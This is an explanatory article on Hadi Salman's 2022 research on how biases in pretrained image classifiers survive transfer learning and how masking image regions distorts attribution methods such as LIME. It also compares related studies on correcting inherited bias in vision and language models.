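# Hadi Salman's work on bias transfer and missingness bias

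## Hadi Salman's two papers and the ideas they use

Hadi Salman is a machine-learning researcher who in 2022 was joint first author of two papers on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Many people who need a classifier download a model that someone else trained and adapt it with pictures of their own. In one paper, Salman and his co-authors found that faults in the original model can survive this adaptation even when the new pictures are carefully chosen. To learn what a classifier relies on, people often hide part of a picture and watch whether the answer changes. In the other paper, Salman and his co-authors found that hiding part of a picture can itself distort the model's answers.

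One person may well take both precautions. Suppose someone adapts a downloaded model to tell cats from dogs and worries that it learned from its original training pictures to treat a human in the frame as a sign of a dog. They choose new training pictures with no humans in them. To check the result, they black out the owner in a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms and see whether the model still classifies the picture as a dog. Salman's paper on bias transfer is relevant to the choice of training pictures, and his paper on missingness bias is relevant to blacking out the owner.

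Salman took degrees in mathematics and mechanical engineering at the American University of Beirut and a master's in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. According to his website, he interned at Uber on autonomous driving, then spent two years at Microsoft Research working on robustness, which is how well a model performs when someone alters its inputs or when they differ from its training data. He then did a doctorate at MIT under Aleksander Mądry, whose group studies the reliability of machine learning. Both papers date from those years. He now works on large language models at OpenAI. His website lists him as a research lead, and LebNet (2025), a Lebanese professional network whose board he joined in August 2025, also reports that he leads a team there.

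*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) is about hiding parts of images. Salman shares first authorship with Saachi Jain, another of Mądry's doctoral students. The other authors are Eric Wong and Mądry at MIT, and Pengchuan Zhang, Vibhav Vineet and Sai Vemprala at Microsoft Research. The team presented it as a poster at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which is about downloaded models, followed as a preprint in July 2022. Salman, Jain, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom are equal first authors, with Wong and Mądry as the other authors. Jain lists this paper with a year but no conference or journal. Both teams released their code.

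In his doctoral thesis, *Towards ML Models That We Can Deploy Confidently* (2023), Salman divides his work into two lines of research. The first concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input designed to alter a model's output. Salman treats them as a threat to defend against, but also uses them to make objects easier for models to recognize, protect photographs from unwanted AI editing and improve transfer learning. The second covers the debugging of models and the unexpected ways in which data can introduce biases, "particularly in the context of transfer learning". The two 2022 papers belong to this second line. So does *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, which Jain, Salman and Alaa Khaddaj published in 2023 as equal first authors, since the thesis ends with a data-based framework for finding biases that a model inherits from its original training data.

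Both parts of the thesis thus involve transfer learning, one as a technique to improve and the other as a way for models to inherit faults. For their experiments on inherited bias, Salman and his co-authors also reused image collections on which he, Ilyas, Engstrom and others had measured the benefits of transfer learning in 2020.

### Transfer learning

Salman and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a researcher who wants to classify animals but has only a small set of labelled pictures. The researcher removes misleading patterns from the set, such as a background that always appears with one species, and checks that every relevant subgroup has enough examples. But a model trained from random weights on so few pictures is not accurate enough.

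Transfer learning is the usual remedy. Someone trains a *source model* on a large dataset, and the researcher then adapts it to the *target task*, here the animals. The standard large dataset for images is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, 118 of them kinds of dog. Target datasets are often tiny by comparison. Salman and colleagues list eleven, including Oxford-IIIT Pets, which has 3,680 training pictures for 37 classes, or about a hundred each. A model that has learned edges, fur and ears from ImageNet needs far fewer examples to learn the difference between two breeds.

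The adaptation is easier to follow with the network in two parts. All layers but the last turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its features, written $\phi(x)$. In ResNet-18, the network that Salman and colleagues used for their main experiments, the list has 512 entries. The last layer then computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the features:

$$\text{scores} = W\phi(x) + b$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest score. An ImageNet model outputs 1,000 scores but the pet classifier needs 37, so the researcher replaces the last layer with a new one that has 37 outputs and random weights. The next step depends on the form of transfer.

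*Fixed-feature transfer* trains only the new layer, $W$ and $b$, and freezes the weights inside $\phi$. For the pets that means 37 × 513, or 18,981, adjustable numbers in a network of roughly twelve million. The procedure amounts to fitting a linear classifier on features that the source model supplies. (The freeze has one small gap in these experiments: the network also keeps running statistics with which it rescales the signals between layers, and those go on updating.)

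*Full-network fine-tuning* updates every weight, including those in $\phi$, so the source model is only a starting point. Salman and colleagues used the same training settings for both forms so that a difference between them would not come from, for example, a different learning rate.

In this work, a *bias* is a strong sensitivity to a feature that should not determine the answer. Examples include a face classifier that relies on gender when it should judge age, and an object classifier that relies on the background. Earlier researchers had shown that ImageNet models rely heavily on texture, and that models can depend on an object's position in the frame or the direction it faces. A researcher who knows this may still see no way for a model to learn a bias about pets, because every example of the target task comes from the cleaned dataset.

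The bias may come from $\phi$. Suppose one of the 512 features responds to human figures. Under fixed-feature transfer, the new layer can give that feature a large or small weight but cannot remove it. Full-network fine-tuning could rewrite the feature, but training on a few thousand pet pictures is not guaranteed to do so. The risk is *bias transfer*, the persistence of a source model's bias after adaptation, which Salman and colleagues observed with both methods.

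### Two ways to process a picture

ResNet-18 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). The other relevant architecture is the vision transformer (ViT), which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper. Both can take the same input, typically a 224-by-224-pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, but they process the pixel grid differently.

A CNN slides filters across an image. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The output is a map of where some pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over those maps. Each number in an early layer depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, but this region grows in deeper layers, until the last layers combine information from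 the whole image.

All of this requires a value at every position, and no pixel value means "nothing here". A user can set a region to black, grey or random noise, but the filters still process each of those as a pattern of pixels, and a black square has four sharp edges.

A ViT first cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. It converts the 768 numbers in each patch into a *token*, a vector that also carries a code for the patch's position. Without this code, shuffling the patches would not change the result, because the later layers treat the tokens as an unordered set.

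Those later layers use self-attention. For each token, a layer computes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. A patch in one corner can therefore affect the representation of a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on, whereas a CNN would need many layers to combine information from the two. Because the calculation works for any number of tokens, not just 196, Jain and colleagues can delete the tokens of the patches they want to remove instead of painting those patches black.

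To compare models of similar size, they paired ResNet-50, which has 26 million weights, with a ViT of 22 million, and ResNet-18 with a smaller ViT of 5 million. The second pair is less closely matched, but its CNN is the larger model.

### Feature attribution and LIME

A classifier's accuracy does not show what its answers are based on. The MIT group's blog post on the second paper, also titled *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, mentions medical image models that relied on pen marks left by radiologists. Such a model can score well on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data and fail on unmarked scans from elsewhere.

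Feature attribution methods are meant to catch this sort of thing. For a given input and prediction, they score how much each part of the input contributed. Some use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others compare the model's output with and without a feature. This second approach depends on *missingness*, the absence of a feature from the input. In text, you can delete a word and run the model on the rest of the sentence. In an image, the removed region has to be filled with some pixel values, at least for a CNN.

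Jain and colleagues used LIME, one of the most common methods of this kind. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published it in 2016. The name is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Local" means that it explains a single prediction, and "model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

1. Divide the picture into regions. In their main experiments these are the 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels; in others they are *superpixels*, irregular areas of similar colour.
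2. Switch a random subset of the regions off and leave the rest on. Repeat to get 1,000 altered versions of the picture.
3. Run the model on each version and record its score for the class it originally predicted. The score is the *logit*, the raw number before the model converts its scores into probabilities.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded score from the list of regions that were on.
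5. Read the fitted weight of each region as its importance. The regions with the highest weights make up the explanation.

The sampling in step 2 is unavoidable, because 196 regions allow about $10^{59}$ on-off combinations. For step 4, write $z_{ji} = 1$ if region $i$ is on in version $j$ and $0$ if it is off, and let $s_j$ be the model's score for that version. Ridge regression chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimize

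$$\sum_{j=1}^{1000}\Big(s_j - \beta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{196}\beta_i z_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{196}\beta_i^2$$

The first term measures how badly the linear model predicts the scores. The second penalizes large weights, with a strength set by $\lambda$, which makes the estimates more stable when there are many regions and only a thousand observations. The blog post describes the usual fit as sparse, with most regions getting a weight of exactly zero. Ridge regression shrinks weights but usually doesn't make them zero, so patches generally keep some weight, and the user decides how many of the top-ranked patches to look at.

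Suppose we divide the picture of the dog in its owner's arms into the dog's head, the owner and the wall behind them. The score for "dog" is 8 with every region on. Turning off the head always lowers the score by 5, turning off the owner always lowers it by 1, and turning off the wall has no effect. Apart from slight shrinkage due to the penalty, LIME returns weights of 5, 1 and 0. The user concludes that the model relies mostly on the head and a little on the owner. The reliance on the owner might be worth a closer look if the training pictures often showed dogs with people.

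A weighted sum only roughly approximates a neural network. If the network needs just one of the dog's ears to reach its answer, removing one ear changes nothing, but removing both changes the output a lot. No pair of fixed weights can express that. LIME's users accept this limitation to get an explanation they can read.

Step 2 has a different problem. Almost every score used in the regression comes from a picture with regions switched off, usually many at once. For a CNN, switching off a region means painting it a baseline colour such as black. If the black shape where the owner had been, rather than the owner's absence, caused the drop of 1 in the example, the regression would still attribute the drop to the owner.

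## Planted and natural biases that survive fine-tuning

A source model's bias may survive adaptation because the target data contain nothing to correct it. Salman and colleagues made this argument for a linear classifier and then ran experiments on neural networks.

### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes needs only one score, $w^\top x$, for an input $x$ and weights $w$, and it predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A bias of this classifier is a direction $v$ for which $|w^\top v|$ is large, so adding $v$ to an input changes the score a lot.

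Fine-tuning starts from the source weights and adjusts them with target examples. For an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, which is 0 or 1, the gradient of the logistic loss is

$$\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error on that example, so each step changes the weights by a multiple of $x_i$. (Salman and colleagues describe training with squared loss but print the logistic gradient. The argument holds for both, because the squared-loss gradient is also a multiple of $x_i$.) The total change is therefore a weighted sum of target inputs, however long training lasts. The weights don't change in any direction at right angles to all of those inputs.

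Suppose the source weights are (1, 0, 2) and every target input has zero as its third entry. The input (1, 1, 0), with label 0, gets a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73 for label 1. One step with a learning rate of 1 subtracts 0.73 × (1, 1, 0), which gives weights of (0.27, −0.73, 2). Later steps keep changing the first two weights but never the third, so adding a trigger of (0, 0, 1) to any input still raises its score by 2. This moves an input with a score of −1 to +1 and flips the model's answer.

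This holds only if the bias lies at least partly in a direction that fine-tuning can't reach. At least one such direction exists whenever there are fewer target examples than input dimensions. The training must also not use weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, because it would gradually shrink the third weight too.

The end point of the training has an exact formula in linear regression, which Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, restate from earlier work. Let $\theta_S$ be the source weights and $\theta_T$ the weights that generate the target labels. If there are fewer examples than dimensions and gradient descent brings the training error to zero, the fine-tuned weights are

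$$P_\perp\theta_S + P_\parallel\theta_T$$

$P_\parallel$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span of the target inputs, and $P_\perp$ keeps the rest. If the correct target weights in the example were (0, 3, 0), fine-tuning would end at (0, 3, 2). The leftover 2 causes no errors on new target inputs as long as their third coordinate is also zero. A test set collected in the same way as the training data would therefore not reveal it.

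A network with several layers may not behave this way. Shachaf and colleagues found the effect of fine-tuning "markedly different" even when every layer is linear. Suppose a second layer multiplies the score in the example by 1. If training on the target task changes that multiplier to 0.5, it halves the trigger's effect, even though the third weight is still 2.

The condition on the number of examples is also harder to apply to a ResNet-18. Its input has 150,528 numbers, more than the number of training pictures in any of the eleven target datasets. But fixed-feature transfer trains only the last layer, which receives 512 features, fewer than the 2,040 pictures in the smallest target dataset. That layer starts from random weights, so any bias has to come through the frozen features. The linear argument shows how a bias could survive, but experiments are needed to show whether it does in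 real networks.

### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Security researchers had already planted biases of this kind. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a fixed pattern, the *trigger*, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then tends to predict that class whenever the trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a detector of US traffic signs and found that it still responded to the trigger after they adapted it to Swedish signs.

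Salman and colleagues used a gentler version. They added a yellow square to a share of ImageNet's dog pictures, for example 10%, and left the labels unchanged. This associates the square with dogs. Dogs make up about an eighth of ImageNet's classes, so 10% of the dog pictures is a little over 1% of the whole dataset. The team trained ResNet-18 models on the altered ImageNet and on a clean copy, then adapted both to various target tasks whose training pictures had no yellow squares.

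They measured the bias by the *attack success rate* (ASR):

$$\text{ASR}(C, T) = \Pr\big[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; C(x) = y\,\big]$$

$C$ is the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $T$ the operation that adds the trigger. The condition after the bar excludes images the model misclassifies even without the trigger. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, but misclassifies 270 of those 900 when the square is added, the attack success rate is 30%.

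That number doesn't isolate the planted bias, because a yellow square can cover a bird's head or distort a colour that the model uses, and so will cause some errors in any classifier. The experiment therefore needs a clean source model for comparison. If the model adapted from clean ImageNet loses 90 of its 900 correct answers when the square is added, its rate is 10%, and only the other 20 percentage points are due to the planted bias.

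The rate does not show which wrong class the model chose. It may also miss part of the effect, because dogs are one of the ten classes in the target dataset, CIFAR-10. If the square pushes a model towards "dog", the model still classifies pictures of dogs correctly, so they add nothing to the rate.

With fixed-feature transfer, models from the altered source had a higher attack success rate than models from the clean source across target datasets, over five random trials. With full-network fine-tuning, the gap was smaller but remained. The paper plots these rates without tabulating them, and it draws conclusions about which rate is higher, not how many errors a user should expect.

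The smaller gap makes sense because full-network fine-tuning can overwrite the source model's filters for the yellow square as it adapts them to other patterns. With either method, though, the new last layer learns its weights for those filters from pictures without the square, so training doesn't penalize bad weights.

Salman and colleagues also varied the share of dog pictures with the square. The source model became more sensitive to the square as that share grew. The bias transferred to models adapted to CIFAR-10 even when only a small fraction of the source data had the square, but larger fractions did not reliably make the transferred bias stronger.

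They conclude that the strength of the link between trigger and label does not affect the final model, but the experiment supports a narrower claim because it varied only how often the square appeared on dogs and never put it on anything else. If 70% of the squares had appeared on dogs and 30% on other things, the bias might have transferred differently. The lack of effect was also measured on only one target dataset. One possible explanation is that the network needs only a few examples to learn to detect the square, while further examples mostly increase the weight given to it by the last layer, which adaptation discards. If this is right, the source model's sensitivity to a feature does not reliably predict how much of that sensitivity an adapted model will inherit.

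Network architecture matters more than the main experiments suggest. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the basic test with several other standard architectures. They trained each one once on clean ImageNet and once on altered ImageNet, then adapted both versions to clean CIFAR-10. The bias carried over in every architecture under fixed-feature transfer, but all except ResNet-18 seemed more resistant to the trigger under full-network fine-tuning.

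The evidence that a planted bias survives full-network fine-tuning across many target tasks comes from ResNet-18, a small network and the most susceptible of those the team tried. The appendix covers only CIFAR-10, so it does not show how resistant the other networks are in general. CIFAR-10 is one of the larger target datasets, and its 50,000 training pictures give fine-tuning many more chances to overwrite old filters than 3,680 pictures of pets would. Still, a different network may inherit less of the bias than ResNet-18 did when all its weights are fine-tuned.

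### Dogs photographed with people

Unless someone has tampered with the source data, a model's biases will not involve yellow squares. Salman and colleagues therefore turned to a bias that can arise in ordinary photographs. MS-COCO is a collection of everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them, so the team could select pictures of cats and dogs according to whether a person was also present. The paper's appendix gives the make-up of the two source datasets as follows:

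| Source dataset | Cats with people | Cats without people | Dogs with people | Dogs without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

These numbers do not quite match Salman and colleagues' main text, where the dogs in the biased dataset always appear with people. In the table, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats do. Either way, a person in the picture is a strong sign of a dog. The biased dataset's row has the same four numbers as the corresponding row for the paper's separate study of faces, so it may be a copying error.

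If the row for the unbiased dataset is correct, it is a bigger problem. The dataset would have ten cats for every dog and about a ninth as many pictures as the biased one, so the two source models would differ in more than their exposure to people. Salman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each model's performance on pictures with and without people. Training on too few dogs would affect performance on both kinds of picture.

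They then fine-tuned each source model on 485 new pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none with people, and tested it on pictures from MS-COCO's test set. The models from the biased source were still highly sensitive to people under both fixed-feature transfer and full-network fine-tuning. The fine-tuning included weight decay, but over about 100 updates it would have shrunk an otherwise unchanged weight by less than 0.1%.

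Even the unbiased source model reacted slightly to people, although its training images contained none. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the pictures were responsible. Photographs of people, for example, may well contain more furniture or leads. As with the yellow square, the adapted model's sensitivity has to be judged against a comparison model.

This study has one advantage over the experiments with the square because its test pictures are real, unedited photographs. A pet classifier will encounter pictures of cats on people's laps in real use. However, the researchers created the bias by choosing the source pictures, and the model's source and target tasks are both to tell cats from dogs. Fine-tuning for the same task probably needs to change the network less than fine-tuning for a new one, which would help the bias survive.

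### Fences, tennis balls and hats

To find out whether biases transfer without any such selection, Salman and colleagues looked for biases that ImageNet models already have. They chose visual features that are typical of one ImageNet class and easy to paste onto a picture: a chain-link pattern, a round yellow shape and a hat. Pasting each feature onto ImageNet pictures shifted the model's predictions towards "chainlink fence", "tennis ball" and "cowboy hat" respectively.

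Next they adapted ImageNet models to CIFAR-10, which has no class for any of these objects, and trained other models on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They pasted the features onto the test images and recorded how often each model predicted each of the ten classes. The test set has the same number of images in each class, so an accurate model that ignores the pasted feature should predict each class about 10% of the time. The models trained from scratch stayed close to that, but the adapted models' predictions were heavily skewed after both fixed-feature transfer and full-network fine-tuning.

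The target task has no "chainlink fence" class, so the adapted model's sensitivity to fences has to appear as some other prediction. For example, one of the network's features might respond strongly to chain-link patterns and weakly to truck grilles. If the new last layer gives this feature a positive weight for "truck" as it learns to recognize trucks, a fence across a picture of a frog can activate the feature far more than any grille did in training, and the model then predicts "truck". The user sees only an odd mistake, with no sign of its connection to an ImageNet class.

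The same pattern appeared on other target datasets. The chain-link overlay skewed the answers of adapted models on collections of birds, flowers, food and scenes. The tennis-ball overlay did so on birds, scenes, aircraft and CIFAR-100. The team tested the hat only on CIFAR-10. Models trained from scratch did not show the skew in any of these cases.

The comparison with models trained from scratch ties the skew to ImageNet training, but it doesn't isolate the fence pictures as the cause. That would require an ImageNet model trained without the fence class, equivalent to the clean source model in the yellow-square study. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a framework for measuring how the make-up of a source dataset affects performance on a target task. An even spread of answers also doesn't show that a model trained from scratch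 handles the overlay well. The overlay could cause many errors without skewing the answers, because a model that guessed at random would give each of the ten answers equally often.

Pasting a feature onto a picture is a good test of a model's sensitivity to that feature, because only the part it covers changes. The test does not show how many mistakes the bias causes in normal use, which depends on how often the feature occurs and whether a real one has the same effect as a pasted one. Suppose a fence turns 40% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. If one picture in 1,000 contains a fence, the bias causes at most 4 extra errors in 10,000 pictures. In an app that identifies zoo animals, where perhaps half the pictures contain a fence, it could cause up to 2,000. Salman and colleagues do not estimate how often these features occur in the target datasets.

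Adapted models can also be less biased than models trained from scratch. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), the fine-tuned models had slightly less position bias, which is reliance on where in the frame something appears. However, unlike a chain-link pattern in CIFAR-10, position can help predict the labels of the target datasets, so a model trained from scratch can learn the bias directly from them.

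A shortcut can also survive fine-tuning when it is useful on the target data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines one component of a vision transformer that responds to the text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. It did so in 61.5% of the test images before full-network fine-tuning on X-rays and in 62.5% afterward, including 121 of the original 123 images. The annotations in the training data were correlated with how common disease was at each hospital, so fine-tuning did not discourage the model from using them.

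## Whether new training data can remove an inherited bias

In most of the experiments so far, nothing in the target pictures discouraged the model from relying on its bias. A researcher who knows about a bias can keep it out of the target data and also add pictures on which relying on it leads to mistakes.

### Adding the trigger to the target pictures

Salman and colleagues tried this by adding the planted trigger, a yellow square, evenly across the target classes, so that it no longer predicted the label. This corrected the bias under full-network fine-tuning, but part of it remained under fixed-feature transfer.

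The frozen features probably explain the difference. Suppose one of them responds to both dog fur and yellow squares. Giving it a weight of zero in the new last layer would remove the square's effect but also lose useful information about fur, so training arrives at a weight that keeps some of both. Fine-tuning the whole network can change the feature itself so that it responds only to fur.

This is an easy case for a correction because the researchers knew exactly what the trigger looked like and could paste it onto any picture.

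### Gender and age in photographs of faces

The team's study of faces concerns a social stereotype, not a visual pattern like the square. Models classified faces as young or old using photographs from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity pictures labelled with attributes such as gender and age. The biased source set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. A model that answered "old" for every man and "young" for every woman would be right 80% of the time on this set. A comparison set had 2,500 pictures of each group.

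Salman and colleagues then adapted the source models to three sets of new faces:

| Target set | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Gender gives no information about age in any of these sets. The women-only set resembles the earlier experiments because it has no men on whom the model could make a mistake that reveals the bias. The other two contain both young men and old women, so a model that relies on the stereotype makes errors in training. Each target set is as large as the source set.

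The bias persisted in all three cases, under both fixed-feature transfer and full-network fine-tuning. The team measured the bias as the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women. The mix of men and women in the target set affected whether a model was more sensitive to men or to women, but models from the biased source were always more sensitive to gender than those from the balanced source.

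Salman and colleagues describe their last CelebA plot inconsistently. In the main text, they say the model was adapted to a set with equal numbers of men and women, but in the appendix they say they plotted the set with 80% women. The conclusion is the same either way, because the appendix includes results for all three sets.

Full-network fine-tuning corrected the bias caused by the yellow square but not the link between gender and age. A plausible reason is that hair, skin and make-up carry information about both gender and age, so a network can't just stop using them, whereas a yellow square has nothing to do with what a dog looks like.

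### Changing the mix of target pictures

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more hopeful. They agree that adapted models can inherit bias, but found that modest changes to the target data correct much of it, often with little loss of accuracy. They used ResNet-50 and finetuned all of its weights.

To test whether models inherit bias, Salman and his colleagues trained one source model to classify gender in CelebA, and three comparison models to recognize hats, bangs or chubby faces. They adapted each to 11 other attributes, with 1,024 pictures per attribute. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without an attribute whom the model labels as having it. The model trained on gender led to more bias than the comparison models for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags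 under the eyes, but not for the other seven attributes.

A model was more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, and when the attribute was harder for a network to learn than gender. More target pictures usually helped. The models from the gender source and the comparison source became equally biased at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. On a heavily skewed part of MS-COCO, however, the difference in bias grew when Wang and Russakovsky increased the number of pictures from 1,000 to 10,000. They suspect that models trained on such skewed data continue to benefit from the shortcut.

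Wang and Russakovsky tested the correction on widely used pretrained models and on target data that had its own correlation. In one case, women made up half of the people in the pictures but only 20% of those with eye bags. They raised that share in the training data, either with new pictures or by giving some of the existing pictures more weight, and left the test data unchanged. The results below are for MoCo, a model pretrained without labels, which was both the most accurate starting point and the most biased.

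| Women among people with eye bags | AUC, new pictures | Gap, new pictures | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random picture with eye bags than to a random one without. A gap of −0.46 means the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. If half of the 1,024 pictures showed eye bags, the step from 20% to 30% would mean swapping about 51 pictures of men with eye bags for pictures of women with eye bags. This change cut the gap by about two fifths without lowering AUC. With only 128 target pictures, reducing the gap took larger changes.

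Results for everyday objects in MS-COCO were similar but noisier. For chairs, the same kind of change reduced one pretrained model's gap from −0.024 to −0.002 while AUC stayed at 0.84, although the gap was small to begin with.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation, such as a source model trained on pictures of pump soap but never bar soap. They adapted an ImageNet model to recognize household objects with 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. The model's top five predictions included the right object for 8.4% of Dollar Street test pictures. Starting from a source model trained on more diverse pictures raised this to 13.1%. Doubling the share of Dollar Street pictures to 20%, from about 13 pictures to 26, raised the ImageNet model's result to 21.7%. But the new pictures fill a gap in what the model has learned, which is probably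 easier than breaking a false link between gender and age.

### How far the two papers disagree

Wang and Russakovsky think they reached a different conclusion from Salman and colleagues because Salman's team froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square results, but it doesn't explain the CelebA study, in which the bias also survived full-network fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures, more than twice as many as the eye-bag models needed to converge.

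Other differences may matter more. In Salman's study, the source and target tasks were both to tell old faces from young ones, so the source model had already learned to use the stereotype to judge age. Wang and Russakovsky's gender model had been trained to recognize gender, but not to connect it with eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for good training settings for each task and used a larger network than the easily biased ResNet-18. Neither team varied these factors one at a time.

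The two papers also differ in whether the target data contained the bias. In Wang and Russakovsky's eye-bag experiment, the target data linked eye bags to men, so even a model that started from random weights could learn the bias. Making the data more balanced weakens that link, so the drop from 46 points to 5 doesn't show how much of the removed bias came from the source model. In Salman's CelebA study, gender and age were already unrelated in the target data, so the difference between models from biased and balanced sources must be inherited.

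Salman and colleagues went no further than balancing the target set. Wang and Russakovsky suggest sometimes overcorrecting, which in the age task would mean collecting more old women than old men. That might have removed the remaining bias, but it could also have created the opposite one. The two papers' results are compatible if balanced data leave some inherited bias behind and a different mix can offset it. A balanced target set is therefore not enough evidence that a model is unbiased, and users would have to measure the adapted model's errors for each group and adjust the mix if necessary.

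### What pretraining can and cannot fix

In a later paper from Mądry's group, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose a rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its target data but doesn't correct biases in that data.

They derive the idea from a theorem about linear classifiers, which divides the final weights into the same two parts as the formula for linear regression. Pretraining does not affect the final model's predictions for inputs in the span of the target data, but it can improve or worsen them for all other inputs.

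Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on altered versions of ImageNet. In one, they gave half of the training pictures a colour tint specific to their class and tinted the rest at random, then tinted all the test pictures at random. Pretrained models did hardly better on these than would be expected of models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on ordinary pictures. In another, they turned only the test pictures upside down, and the pretrained models had a clear advantage.

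If a model learns to handle variety during pretraining, the fine-tuning set can be small and uniform as long as it is free of bias. The team tested this with hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of women but 2% of men are blond. They took 32 pictures of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, blond or not. Apart from hair colour, the two classes then looked almost the same. CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, was more robust across the four combinations of gender and hair colour when fine-tuned on these 64 pictures than when fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Models trained from scratch needed many more of the edited pictures to become comparably accurate.

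Neither the 64 pictures nor the dataset on which Salman's age classifier stayed biased included any men, so each model's behaviour on men depended heavily on what it had learned before. Salman and colleagues had trained their source model to associate men with old age, whereas CLIP apparently had no equally harmful association between men and hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that, when the tennis-ball bias transferred, pretraining provided a "*harmful* prior for how to extrapolate". A small curated dataset is therefore safe only if the source model behaves well on whatever the dataset leaves out.

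The rule fits less well for the CelebA set with equal numbers of men and women. That set included men, so the target data should have determined the model's predictions for them, yet some of the bias survived. The theorem covers only a linear model trained to the minimum of its loss. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways, and its starting weights affect which one training produces.

Someone who can retrain the source model can also look for the source data responsible for the bias. Jain and colleagues trained 7,540 models on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and used them to trace why the adapted model often mistook one CIFAR-10 dog for a horse. They traced the error to the class "sorrel horse", and the model got the image right more often without that class.

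### Stereotypes in language models

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied the same question for social stereotypes in language models in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", that stereotypes learned in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour after a model is adapted to a task. In models that learn by filling in hidden words, they found that bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of the final bias than bias in the pretrained model did. This seems to favour correcting the target data, but Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that changing the bias of the fine-tuning data in those experiments affected only models without pretraining.

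Most people now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested this kind of adaptation in Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3. The models read sentences that mentioned two people by occupation and had to decide which one a pronoun referred to. Earlier studies had often measured bias differently before and after adaptation, so a weak correlation might have been due to the measures. The Apple team measured bias both times by how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

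They calculated this for 40 occupations, once from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations of the sentence and once from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in every model. They state that their study "makes no claims about causality". Both measurements come from the same weights, so close agreement is less surprising than it would be after fine-tuning. But they also compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, which changes the weights, and the correlation was at least 0.98.

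A high correlation shows that the pattern of bias across occupations stayed the same, but the bias can still have weakened. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. With a simple prompt, Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22% to 10%. The Apple team also gave the smaller Llama model 100 worked examples that contradicted the stereotypes, with more examples for the occupations on which it was most biased. Its average bias was 15%, compared with 28% without examples, but the correlation with its original biases was still 0.91. As in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, well-chosen examples reduced the bias a lot but didn't eliminate it.

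### Mixed results in newer vision models

Ramos and colleagues tested whether social bias in CLIP transfers to systems built on it. They chose ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and used each to process images in a system that writes captions and answers questions about pictures. They froze both CLIP and the language model, and trained only a small network to connect them. They then calculated 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the full system, using various measures related to gender, skin tone and ethnicity. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

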